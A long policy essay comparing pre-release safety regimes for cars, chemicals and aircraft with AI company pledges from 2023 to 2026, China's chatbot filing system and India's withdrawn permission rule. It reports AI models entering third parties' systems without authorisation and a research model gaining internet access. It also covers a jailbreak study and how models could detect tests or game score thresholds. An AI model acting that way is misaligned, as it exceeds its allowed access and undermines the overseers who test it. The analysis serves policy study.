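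Just as a car regulator buys test cars from dealers, an AI regulator could open ordinary accounts and test the chatbot that customers use, with no help from the company and less risk that the model detects the test. Self-certification would then carry some weight, because the regulator could discover a false declaration. The published test procedure would be harder to copy, because a developer can train a model on known questions and raise its score without making it safer on others, whereas designing a car for a known crash test usually makes it stronger.

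### Chemicals: notice, and then silence

The White House's environmental advisers called for a law on toxic substances in 1971. Congress argued over it until 1976, when it passed the Toxic Substances Control Act amid alarm about PCBs, industrial fluids that had contaminated rivers and fish, and about workers in Virginia poisoned by the pesticide Kepone.

The Act required a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical. The company had to include any test data it already held, but it did not have to run any tests. If the EPA did not act within the review period, the company could begin production. The 1938 drug law had also allowed a product to go ahead if the regulator did not act, but it required the drug maker to file safety tests.

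*Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that most notices contained no test data of any kind and only about 15% contained data on health or safety. Some tests took more than a year or cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The law also discouraged testing, since a company that found a problem had to hand over the result.

EPA staff made up for missing data by comparing each new molecule with similar ones already tested. In one industry study of polymers, this method predicted harm to rainbow trout very accurately but was wrong about the growth of algae in about a quarter of cases. The agency could order tests only after finding that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which was hard to show without tests, or that people or the environment would have substantial exposure to it. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990) reported that the agency had obtained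 complete test data for six chemicals since 1976.

By 2005 the EPA's reviews had led to action on more than 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals, about 11%. In nearly half of those cases the company withdrew its notice, sometimes after officials had indicated that controls were coming. A notice duty can therefore stop a product even when the product doesn't need formal government approval, though nobody knows how many harmful chemicals passed for lack of data.

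The Act was weaker still against the 62,000 chemicals already on the market. In 1989 the EPA ordered a phase-out of most uses of asbestos, a known cause of cancer. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in 1991 because the agency had not supported it with "substantial evidence", according to another GAO report with the same title. The Act required the EPA to choose the least burdensome measure that would give adequate protection, and the judges faulted it for not properly weighing milder options before choosing a ban. By 2005 the agency had restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals under that part of the Act, none since 1990.

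Congress rewrote the law in 2016, removing the least-burdensome test and letting the EPA order testing without first writing a full regulation. Most importantly for new products, the agency must now make a formal finding on a chemical's risk before anyone may manufacture it, so a company can no longer go ahead just because the agency hasn't objected. Companies still don't have to run a standard set of tests. In 2024 the EPA banned the last type of asbestos still used in the United States.

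The new rule brought delays. The EPA typically made its finding within 90 days less than 10% of the time, according to GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025). Manufacturing Dive reported that one manufacturer was unsure what to submit because the agency's guidance dated from 1997.

One bill in Congress would give government testers 21 days with an AI model before release. The record on chemicals suggests that any such deadline raises two questions: which test results the developer must provide at the start, and whether it may release the model if the testers haven't finished in time. An AI regulator would start with far more evidence than the EPA had, because the leading AI developers already test a great deal, whereas chemical makers seldom tested anything voluntarily. The regulator would have less of this evidence from the many smaller firms that build products on those developers' models.

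### Aircraft: approval by the maker's own staff

In the 1920s, American aircraft manufacturers and airlines pressed for federal regulation because people were afraid to fly. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 led to the first type certificates. A type certificate confirms that a design meets the government's safety standards, and no airliner can enter service without one.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of a design, and Congress lets it delegate the work. The FAA used to appoint the company engineers who acted on its behalf, and they reported to it. Under a system that took effect in the late 2000s, Boeing chose and managed them. When the 737 MAX scandal broke, an FAA office of roughly 40 people supervised about 1,500 Boeing employees doing this work.

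Flying became very safe under delegated certification. From February 2009 until January 2025, no U.S. passenger airline had an accident that killed more than one person. Pilot training, air traffic control and shared data on near misses also contributed, so certification explains only part of the improvement.

The central safety rule is numerical. A failure that would destroy an airliner must be so improbable that engineers expect it less than once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. Testing alone can't demonstrate this. By the rule of three, a maker would need three billion hours without a failure, which is more than 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft. Engineers calculate instead. Suppose each of two sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent. The chance that both fail in the same hour is

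1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000,000,000

or one in ten billion. Milder failures face looser limits, so a great deal depends on how severe the maker judges a failure to be.

Boeing got that judgement wrong on the 737 MAX. The aircraft had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled at steep angles. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, and let it act on a single sensor's reading. Boeing rated a false activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds.

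In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way, killing another 157 people. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft model, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months.

### What the MAX investigators found

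The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested its assumption about pilots without simulating the sensor failure, which sets off several alarms at once. The next month, a panel of American and foreign aviation authorities found that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to judge it, partly because Boeing had provided information in fragments.

The House transportation committee's report of September 2020 was harsher. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the FAA representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

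Boeing had a financial reason to say little about the MCAS software. Airlines wanted a MAX that their existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if such training was required. Notes from a 2013 meeting show staff worrying that describing MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and training. In 2016 Boeing made the software much more powerful and extended it to low speeds. It also asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know about the low-speed change. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA.

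An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and advised against dismantling it. That view has some merit, since FAA engineers with the same incomplete information might well have approved the same design. But the company employees who represented the FAA did have better information, and their employer stood to lose if they passed it on.

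Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act lets the FAA approve or reject each employee who acts for it at the large manufacturers. It also bans interference with these employees' work and protects their right to speak to the agency directly. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command, and people who hide it face penalties. Before the FAA delegates any findings on a new critical system, it must review the system and the manufacturer's assumptions about pilots itself.

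The law has not fully achieved its aims. It set a deadline of December 2022 for certifying new airliners without a modern crew-alerting system, but as the date arrived Congress exempted two unfinished versions of the MAX in exchange for other safety changes. In February 2024 an expert panel created under the law found that Boeing managers could still retaliate against the FAA's representatives, for example through their pay.

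Some proposals for AI would have independent verifiers, not government staff, check models before release. The 737 MAX case suggests that the statute needs to define "independent" by specifying who chooses the verifier, who can dismiss it, and whether it can go to the regulator without the company's consent. A developer would also have to report late changes to a model, since a verifier could otherwise approve an outdated version. Even a well-designed scheme would lack the failure-rate calculations that aircraft engineers rely on. They know roughly how often a sensor fails and can add a second one that fails independently. A language model has no parts with known failure rates, and a prompt that gets past the model's training may also get past the filter behind it.

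## Company pledges on testing, 2023–2026

Congress put legal duties, some of them weak, on the makers of drugs, cars, chemicals and aircraft. With language models, the White House began by asking companies for promises. The companies made three main sets of promises, in Washington in July 2023, in Seoul in May 2024 and in Washington again in September 2026, with no penalty for breaking any of them.

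### The White House commitments of July 2023

On July 21, 2023, President Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight promises. The companies promised to have their AI systems tested internally and externally before release, partly by independent experts. The tests would cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and wider effects on society. The companies also promised to report publicly on their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses.

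The testing promise set no minimum amount of testing, so a company could keep it with a week of work or six months, and it did not specify what should happen if the tests went badly. A longer document released the same day limited the promises to models more powerful than the best then available, including GPT-4, and stated that the companies intended to keep them until regulation on the same subjects took effect.

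OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 showed how little the pledge specified. The *Washington Post* reported that July that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its staff. Both accounts are compatible with the pledge, because OpenAI did test the model before release.

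Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the 16 companies that had joined by then. The researchers turned the eight promises into a detailed rubric and gave credit for publicly disclosed conduct. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

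A company that scored zero here may have guarded its weights well without publishing anything about it. The scores measure disclosure better than safety. The researchers see this as a fault of the pledges themselves, because nobody had set up a way to monitor how companies carried them out or to report it to the public.

Ordinary consumer law came closest to providing a sanction for broken pledges. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, and has often done so over broken privacy promises. But the FTC needs a claim specific enough to be false, and the study found that the wording of the 2023 pledges was often too vague to show what a company had to do.

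### Seoul and the safety frameworks

The Seoul commitments addressed part of this gap. At a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea in May 2024, 16 companies, including xAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, during training. Each company would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. Before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, each would publish a safety framework explaining these measures.

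On paper, this pledge was much stronger than the 2023 one, because a bad result was supposed to stop a release. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them, and a company that broke the pledge would face only criticism.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind did so days before the summit. By March 2025, the evaluator METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, out of the twenty that had signed by then. The deadline therefore seems to have led several companies to publish frameworks. California and New York have since made publishing such frameworks a legal requirement.

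xAI shows how thin compliance could be. The draft it published for the Paris summit covered only future models that it was not yet developing. The company promised a finished version within three months, missed that date, and published one in August 2025.

Companies can also weaken their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise not to train a model unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that halting unilaterally would not help anyone while competitors continued. That may be right, but it means competition first weakened the strongest part of the Seoul text, the promise to stop.

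### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, calling it its most intelligent model, and made it free to the public within days. It did not publish a model card, Google's term for a system card, at the time. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would report on significant new models, and had promised in Seoul to be open about how it assessed them.

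Reporters at TechCrunch and *Fortune* asked where the card was. Tulsee Doshi, who led product development for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental. She said Google had already done safety testing and red teaming and would publish the card when the model became generally available.

Google published the model card on April 16, 22 days after the release. The six-page card did not mention Google's safety framework. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called the documentation meagre and saw signs of a race to the bottom. Around the end of April, Google published a longer version with results from its tests for dangerous abilities.

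That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It also confirmed to *TIME* that it had shared the model with Britain's AI Security Institute only after the March release.

Much of the dispute was over the word "experimental". Google still treated the launch as provisional, although anyone with an account could use the model. A statute that requires a report "at release" would invite the same dispute unless it defines release by who can use the model, regardless of what the company calls the launch.

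The criticism led Google to publish a longer model card within weeks, and when it launched Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published both a model card and a separate report on the model under its safety framework. Google may well have tested Gemini 2.5 Pro adequately before March 25, but outsiders could not tell from these documents whether it had.

### Which firms the pressure moved

xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 with no system card. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly, which is unusual between competitors, and one of them called the launch reckless. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but xAI published no results until August 20, six weeks after launch. OpenAI had itself released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, on the ground that it was not a frontier model.

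The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, tries to rank companies by such conduct in its *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, xAI, Meta, Zhipu (by then called Z.ai) and DeepSeek a D, and Alibaba a D−. The grades depend on the reviewers' judgement and, like the scores for the White House commitments, partly on how much a company publishes. Still, the two assessments used quite different methods, and both found a large spread between companies that faced much the same public criticism.

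Reputational pressure seems to work best on firms that market themselves as careful, and on conduct that outsiders can see. A missing document is easy to notice and easy for the company to supply, but outsiders can't easily see that a company cut its testing from a month to a week unless an employee talks to a newspaper. The pressure has therefore led companies to publish many such documents, usually some weeks late, but there is much less sign that it has lengthened the tests or raised the standard a model has to meet.

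### The accord of September 2026

The third set of promises followed a run of incidents in which AI models broke into other organisations' systems. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering third parties' systems without authorisation, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI).

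Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking into systems or entering them in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
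- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with their findings.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

The accord is more specific than the 2023 pledges about who does the checking, but it is weaker on release. None of the four layers requires a company to wait for a test result before launching a model, or to publish test results. An auditor's finding that a company's controls work as intended also does not show that the model is safe, because the company may have designed those controls to do very little.

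Of the seven companies that signed in July 2023, only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed again. Amazon and Microsoft did not, and neither did any Chinese developer.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fall short, according to Gold and Talcott (2026) in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, but the text specifies none. It does acknowledge that Congress or regulators might one day turn the measures into law. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei described the accord as a start, whereas Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the work as finished.

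Trump then put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC in charge of an AI task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force may let the industry form its own standards body (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). In mid-October it told the companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

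On December 3, the task force and the six companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines, which The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) lists. By December 31, each company is to hire outside auditors, form its internal safety team, publish a process for introducing controls that stop models from entering systems unexpectedly, and draft plans for cybersecurity and biosecurity. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and its board committee is to have met to review compliance. The accord remains nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A company can meet the December deadline for hiring auditors by signing a contract, even if the auditor has not yet examined anything.

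Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, identifies a bigger gap. The accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that designed its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the worst risks, and still announce a favourable report. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may perform them, but the 737 MAX showed that the criticism is sound.

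The accord may still gain some legal force indirectly. On the day the deadlines were set, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors on judging compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use advanced AI. The guidance creates no penalty for breaking the accord, but prosecutors commonly weigh the quality of a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to bring charges under existing law. A company will also find it hard to claim that it didn't know about a weakness once an outside auditor has reported it to a board committee.

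### What OpenAI and Anthropic did on their own

In the same months, two of the signatories went further than the accord required. OpenAI had already announced on August 18, after the first of the summer's incidents, that it would pause some of its training for two weeks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, in training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now trains frontier models without a live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

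The company also introduced safety cases. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long had to produce them. Testers may report that they found no serious problem, but whoever writes a safety case has to explain why that is good evidence of safety. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release. The first review covers internal deployment, which the 2023 promise of testing "before release" arguably left out.

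Anthropic acted without an incident to prompt it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable, a wait he described as an experiment.

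The companies gave something up by taking these steps, so the steps are better evidence of good faith than a signature. They came only months after Anthropic dropped its formal promise to stop, so a company may hold back even when it isn't bound to. But each company chose what would trigger its pause and how long it would last, and can end it at any time. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research throughout.

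Concern about investors and lawsuits was probably a motive alongside public embarrassment. Basu reports that OpenAI had postponed its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", and that Anthropic warned investors of catastrophic risks from its technology in its leaked prospectus. Duball adds that Anthropic also foresaw "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus, and that OpenAI already faced a class action over one of the break-ins. A company about to sell shares has to care what its lawyers and future owners think of its safety record. That pressure could last longer than bad publicity, but it may not affect a company whose owner doesn't need outside money.

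### The case for self-regulation and the reply

The companies' best argument for pledges over legislation is that they know their models and nobody yet knows the right tests. Anthropic changed two of its own risk thresholds in 2026, and a statute that had fixed the old ones would have needed amending. Trump made a simpler version of this argument after the September meeting, saying it was very hard for an outsider to examine such complex models. Pledges are also quick. The six companies agreed in December to have auditors within four weeks, while the Environmental Protection Agency struggles to review a new chemical in 90 days. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the companies have their own reason to be careful, because safety earns them trust.

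Critics answer that a lack of knowledge was not the problem. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings about security months before the company's models began to hack outside systems. According to Duball's account of the report, executives had called for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. If that is accurate, people inside the company understood the danger but were overruled. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

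I find the reply stronger on enforcement than on the content of the rules. The companies' expertise justifies letting them help write the tests and revise them often, but not letting them decide alone whether a test took place, how long it lasted and whether a bad result matters. The pledges since 2023 have been vaguest on those points. A careful company also has something to gain from a legal minimum, which would apply to competitors that never made a voluntary promise. When Anthropic weakened its framework, Kaplan's explanation was that competitors would not stop.

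## China's required assessment and filing, and India's withdrawn permission rule

On July 13, 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator that also oversees online censorship, and six other bodies issued the binding Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. Seven American companies made their promises at the White House eight days later. Since August 15, 2023, many public chatbots in China have needed a safety assessment before launch. India's government made a similar-sounding request in March 2024 and dropped it two weeks later.

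### Who has to file

The Measures apply to anyone offering AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. According to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), the regulations don't define these criteria, but in practice they cover every public-facing AI service, wherever its developer is based.

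A company that builds a model only for its own staff is exempt, and so is a university that uses one for research. A Chinese developer can therefore run its most capable model internally for months without filing anything.

The CAC's stricter draft of April 2023 would have required every provider serving the public to submit an assessment and held them responsible for the truth of their training data. After a month of public comment, the CAC limited the assessment to services that can influence public opinion and softened the duty on training data. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) places these changes in a period from 2022 to early 2025 when Beijing loosened its restrictions on AI to help the economy grow.

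The Measures do not explicitly require the CAC to approve a chatbot. For the filing, they refer to a 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms, which lets a company file up to ten working days after launch. The process is much stricter in practice. Pi and colleagues describe a separate track for large models, with face-to-face consultations and official testing that have no explicit basis in law. Although the Chinese term for filing, *beian*, means putting something on record, Pi and colleagues class the system as approval before sale, and *AIR 2024* (2024), a comparison of government and company rules, calls it licensing.

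### One chatbot's route to launch

A Shanghai company that has trained its own model and wants to open a chatbot to the public first tests the model against the national standard, alone or with a testing firm. Since September 2026, companies have also been able to use a public platform built by the city's certification centre, which checks a model's answers for illegal content, bias and factual errors. Its accuracy in identifying violations is at least 95%, according to the Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市信息安全测评认证中心发布全国首个生成式人工智能安全测试公共服务平台* (2026).

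The company then assembles its documents, which Pi and colleagues list as a security self-assessment, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the set of test questions. The company must also name the person responsible for the algorithm and prove that it employs them.

All this goes to the Shanghai office of the CAC. Officials there question the company, test the model and ask for changes, sometimes over several rounds, before the national CAC completes the filing and issues a number. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that an AI firm in Hangzhou had failed its first attempt and received no clear explanation. The firm asked other companies what to change and passed the second time, after several months.

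Once the company has a filing number, it can launch. It must display the model's name and number in the product, and some app stores reject new apps without a number. It must report any change to the filed information within ten working days. Launching without a filing can lead to removal from app stores, fines and, in extreme cases, criminal charges against the people responsible.

If the company had instead built its chatbot on another firm's filed model, through that model's programming interface, it would need only a lighter registration with the Shanghai office. In December 2026 the cyber bureau of the Ministry of Public Security warned such companies not to treat the underlying model's filing as their own clearance. The bureau wrote that filing is an entry procedure and not proof of safety, in advice carried by Yicai's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全 需要我们共同维护* (2026).

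### The test

The current standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and replaced TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, but it serves as the benchmark for filing a large model.

Both versions list 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the state, separatism, terrorism and ethnic hatred. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of individual rights such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in services that need high reliability, such as medical information.

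The 2024 text sets the minimums below, and the 2025 standard also uses numerical thresholds.

| What the tester checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000, from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
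| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

A model that refused everything would pass the fourth test in the table but fail the fifth. The fifth test's question bank has to cover China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company has to make its chatbot discuss these subjects acceptably rather than avoid them.

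The company writes the questions itself, and because the tests use average scores, a chatbot could on paper pass both while failing every question on terrorism, one of the gravest risks. The general bank needs only 50 questions on terrorism. In a bank of 2,000, that comes to about 25 in a sample of 1,000, so a model could get them all wrong and still score 97.5%. The bank of questions to refuse needs only 20 on terrorism, or about 12 in a sample of 300, and a model that answered all 12 could still refuse 96% of the sample. Officials may well catch such a model in their own tests, but they publish neither their questions nor their results.

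Whether an answer is acceptable is also a matter of judgement. Cui, Fang and colleagues had three legal experts independently label 249 answers for *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (2026). Their agreement was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### What the filing record shows

By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed a filing and another 955 had completed the lighter registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Filings had nearly doubled from 663 at the start of December 2025. The CAC completed 133 of them in September and October, about two a day.

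Registrations are growing faster. There were 68 in May and June, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and 224 in September and October. More companies are building products on models that have already passed, and the lighter check is the only one specific to those products.

The CAC lists only successful filings, so outsiders can't calculate how many applicants fail or give up. No average filing time is published either. The 2022 rule gives officials 30 working days to process a complete algorithm filing, but the Measures set no deadline for testing a large model.

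Two cases give some idea of the delay. *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance* (2024) reports that Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 and opened it to everyone more than five months later, after the government approved its filing. Part of that wait was for the Measures themselves. Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's devices, reached American users in October 2024 but got Chinese clearance only in July 2026 (Tate, 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*). Apple needed Chinese partners, reportedly Baidu and Alibaba, and was negotiating during a trade war, so safety testing probably explains only part of the delay.

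Chinese companies have moved much faster. DeepSeek's first algorithm filing appeared in June 2024, seven months before the model that made it famous. By November 2025 the company had only two entries in the algorithm register, despite releasing many models. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 lists 133 new filings and just one changed filing. The formal check seems to apply mostly when a service first enters the market, and it is unclear how closely officials examine the new models the service later uses. Later changes can introduce risks that the first review did not cover, as Boeing's late change to the 737 MAX software did.

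China's assessment and filing requirement has not kept its developers from competing at the frontier, which weakens the claim that any American requirement would give China the lead. No one knows how much faster they would have moved without it. Local governments also ease the burden. Shenzhen, for example, offers subsidies of up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm.

### Political content and dangerous abilities

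Cui and colleagues tested 20 models with 2,303 questions based on the Chinese requirements. The highest compliance rate they list is 98.3%, for the American model Claude 4.5, compared with 98.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3. Five of the 11 foreign models met the threshold. Chinese models did better on average in every category, but the gap was widest on the constitution and core socialist values and narrow on commercial matters. Much of the standard therefore requires ordinary good behaviour that careful foreign developers already train for, while the distinctively Chinese requirements are political.

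The 31 risks do not include a model helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or escaping human control. The 2024 text urged companies to pay attention to such dangers but set no test for them. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the rules mainly target harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes.

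Two studies suggest that companies build the safeguards their regulator tests. In September 2025 CAISI, the American testing centre, used a common jailbreak (a prompt written to defeat a model's safeguards) on DeepSeek's R1-0528. The model went along with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI belongs to a rival government, and it ran the downloaded weights without the filters of DeepSeek's own service. However, when Cui and colleagues added jailbreak instructions to questions drawn from the Chinese rules, Chinese models still complied with the rules 90.6% of the time, and foreign models only 61.4%. The comparison between the studies is loose because they used different models and different attacks.

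Chinese policy began to address these other dangers more seriously in 2025. A revised AI Safety Governance Framework, published that September, made preventing loss of control a governing principle. It also lists the loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons as a risk, as *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) notes. An amended Cybersecurity Law directs the state to strengthen AI risk monitoring and assessment. A government-affiliated institute examined 15 Chinese code-writing models and rated two as high risk.

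The framework is not binding, and the law sets no test. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require evaluations for catastrophic risk and make frontier developers maintain safety frameworks, much as the Seoul signatories promised to do. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) reports that China's standards body is preparing a mandatory security standard for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that China's current rules cover data, models and their output in detail but don't cover agents at all.

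### Rules for AI companions

China has acted faster on emotional harm. Rules for human-like companion services took effect on July 15, 2026, less than seven months after the CAC published a draft. They ban virtual partners and relatives for minors, content that encourages suicide, and designs that flatter users excessively or foster dependence.

A provider must send an assessment report to the provincial internet office once it has a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, among other triggers, according to Zhang and Cai (2026), in *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规*. A small service may therefore not reach these thresholds until long after launch. This spares start-ups some paperwork, but a companion app can harm users before it reaches either threshold.

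The rules exclude customer service, study aids and work assistants unless they involve sustained emotional interaction. In *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, the legal commentator Zhang (2026) doubts that this distinction will work in practice, because people also grow attached to general chatbots such as ChatGPT. A regulator that classifies products by intended purpose will miss what users do with them, a problem that Carpenter and Ezell raised about copying the FDA.

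### India's advisory of March 2024

In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies as fascist. Weeks before a general election, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior minister for information technology, accused Google of breaking Indian law.

On March 1 the ministry sent online platforms an advisory telling them to get the government's "explicit permission" before making "under-testing" or unreliable AI models available to Indian users, and to label their output as possibly wrong. The ministry also told the platforms to keep their AI from threatening the integrity of elections and to report on their compliance within 15 days.

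India's permission rule did not define an under-tested model or specify what testing would be enough, which office would grant permission, or how soon. The ministry relied on the Information Technology Act, which deals with platforms' liability for what their users post and contains no licensing scheme for AI models.

Founders and investors objected within days. Aravind Srinivas, the Indian-born chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a bad move. Pratik Desai, who was building AI tools for Indian farmers, wrote that he felt like a fool for bringing his work to India. On March 4 Chandrasekhar said the permission rule was meant for large platforms, not start-ups, though the advisory contained no such exemption. He described permission and labelling as insurance for companies against lawsuits from users.

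On March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that no longer required permission or a compliance report, and asked companies to label unreliable models and make synthetic media identifiable. India has kept this approach. In its AI governance guidelines of November 2025, it saw no need for a separate AI law at that stage, and in February 2026 it made labelling synthetic media mandatory.

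### Why China's gate lasted

In July 2023, a CAC spokesperson gave fairly ordinary reasons for the Measures, saying that generative AI had brought false information, privacy violations, data security problems and discrimination, and that the rules would help the industry develop healthily. Critics see political control as the main purpose, and the list of risks gives them good reason to. But a wish for control doesn't fully explain the difference between China and India, since the Indian advisory also followed a political embarrassment.

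China added generative AI to a system it had used since 2022 to register recommendation algorithms, which already had an online portal and provincial offices. Pi and colleagues describe the register as scaffolding on which regulators can keep building. India had a political opening but no worked-out proposal, and according to Kingdon's account, attempts made under those conditions usually fail.

The two governments also faced Collingridge's dilemma at different stages. When the Measures took effect, Chinese companies had barely begun to open their chatbots to the public and OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so the required assessment took nothing away from most users. By March 2024, Indians were using ChatGPT and Gemini every day and start-ups were building on foreign models, so a permission rule threatened products already in use.

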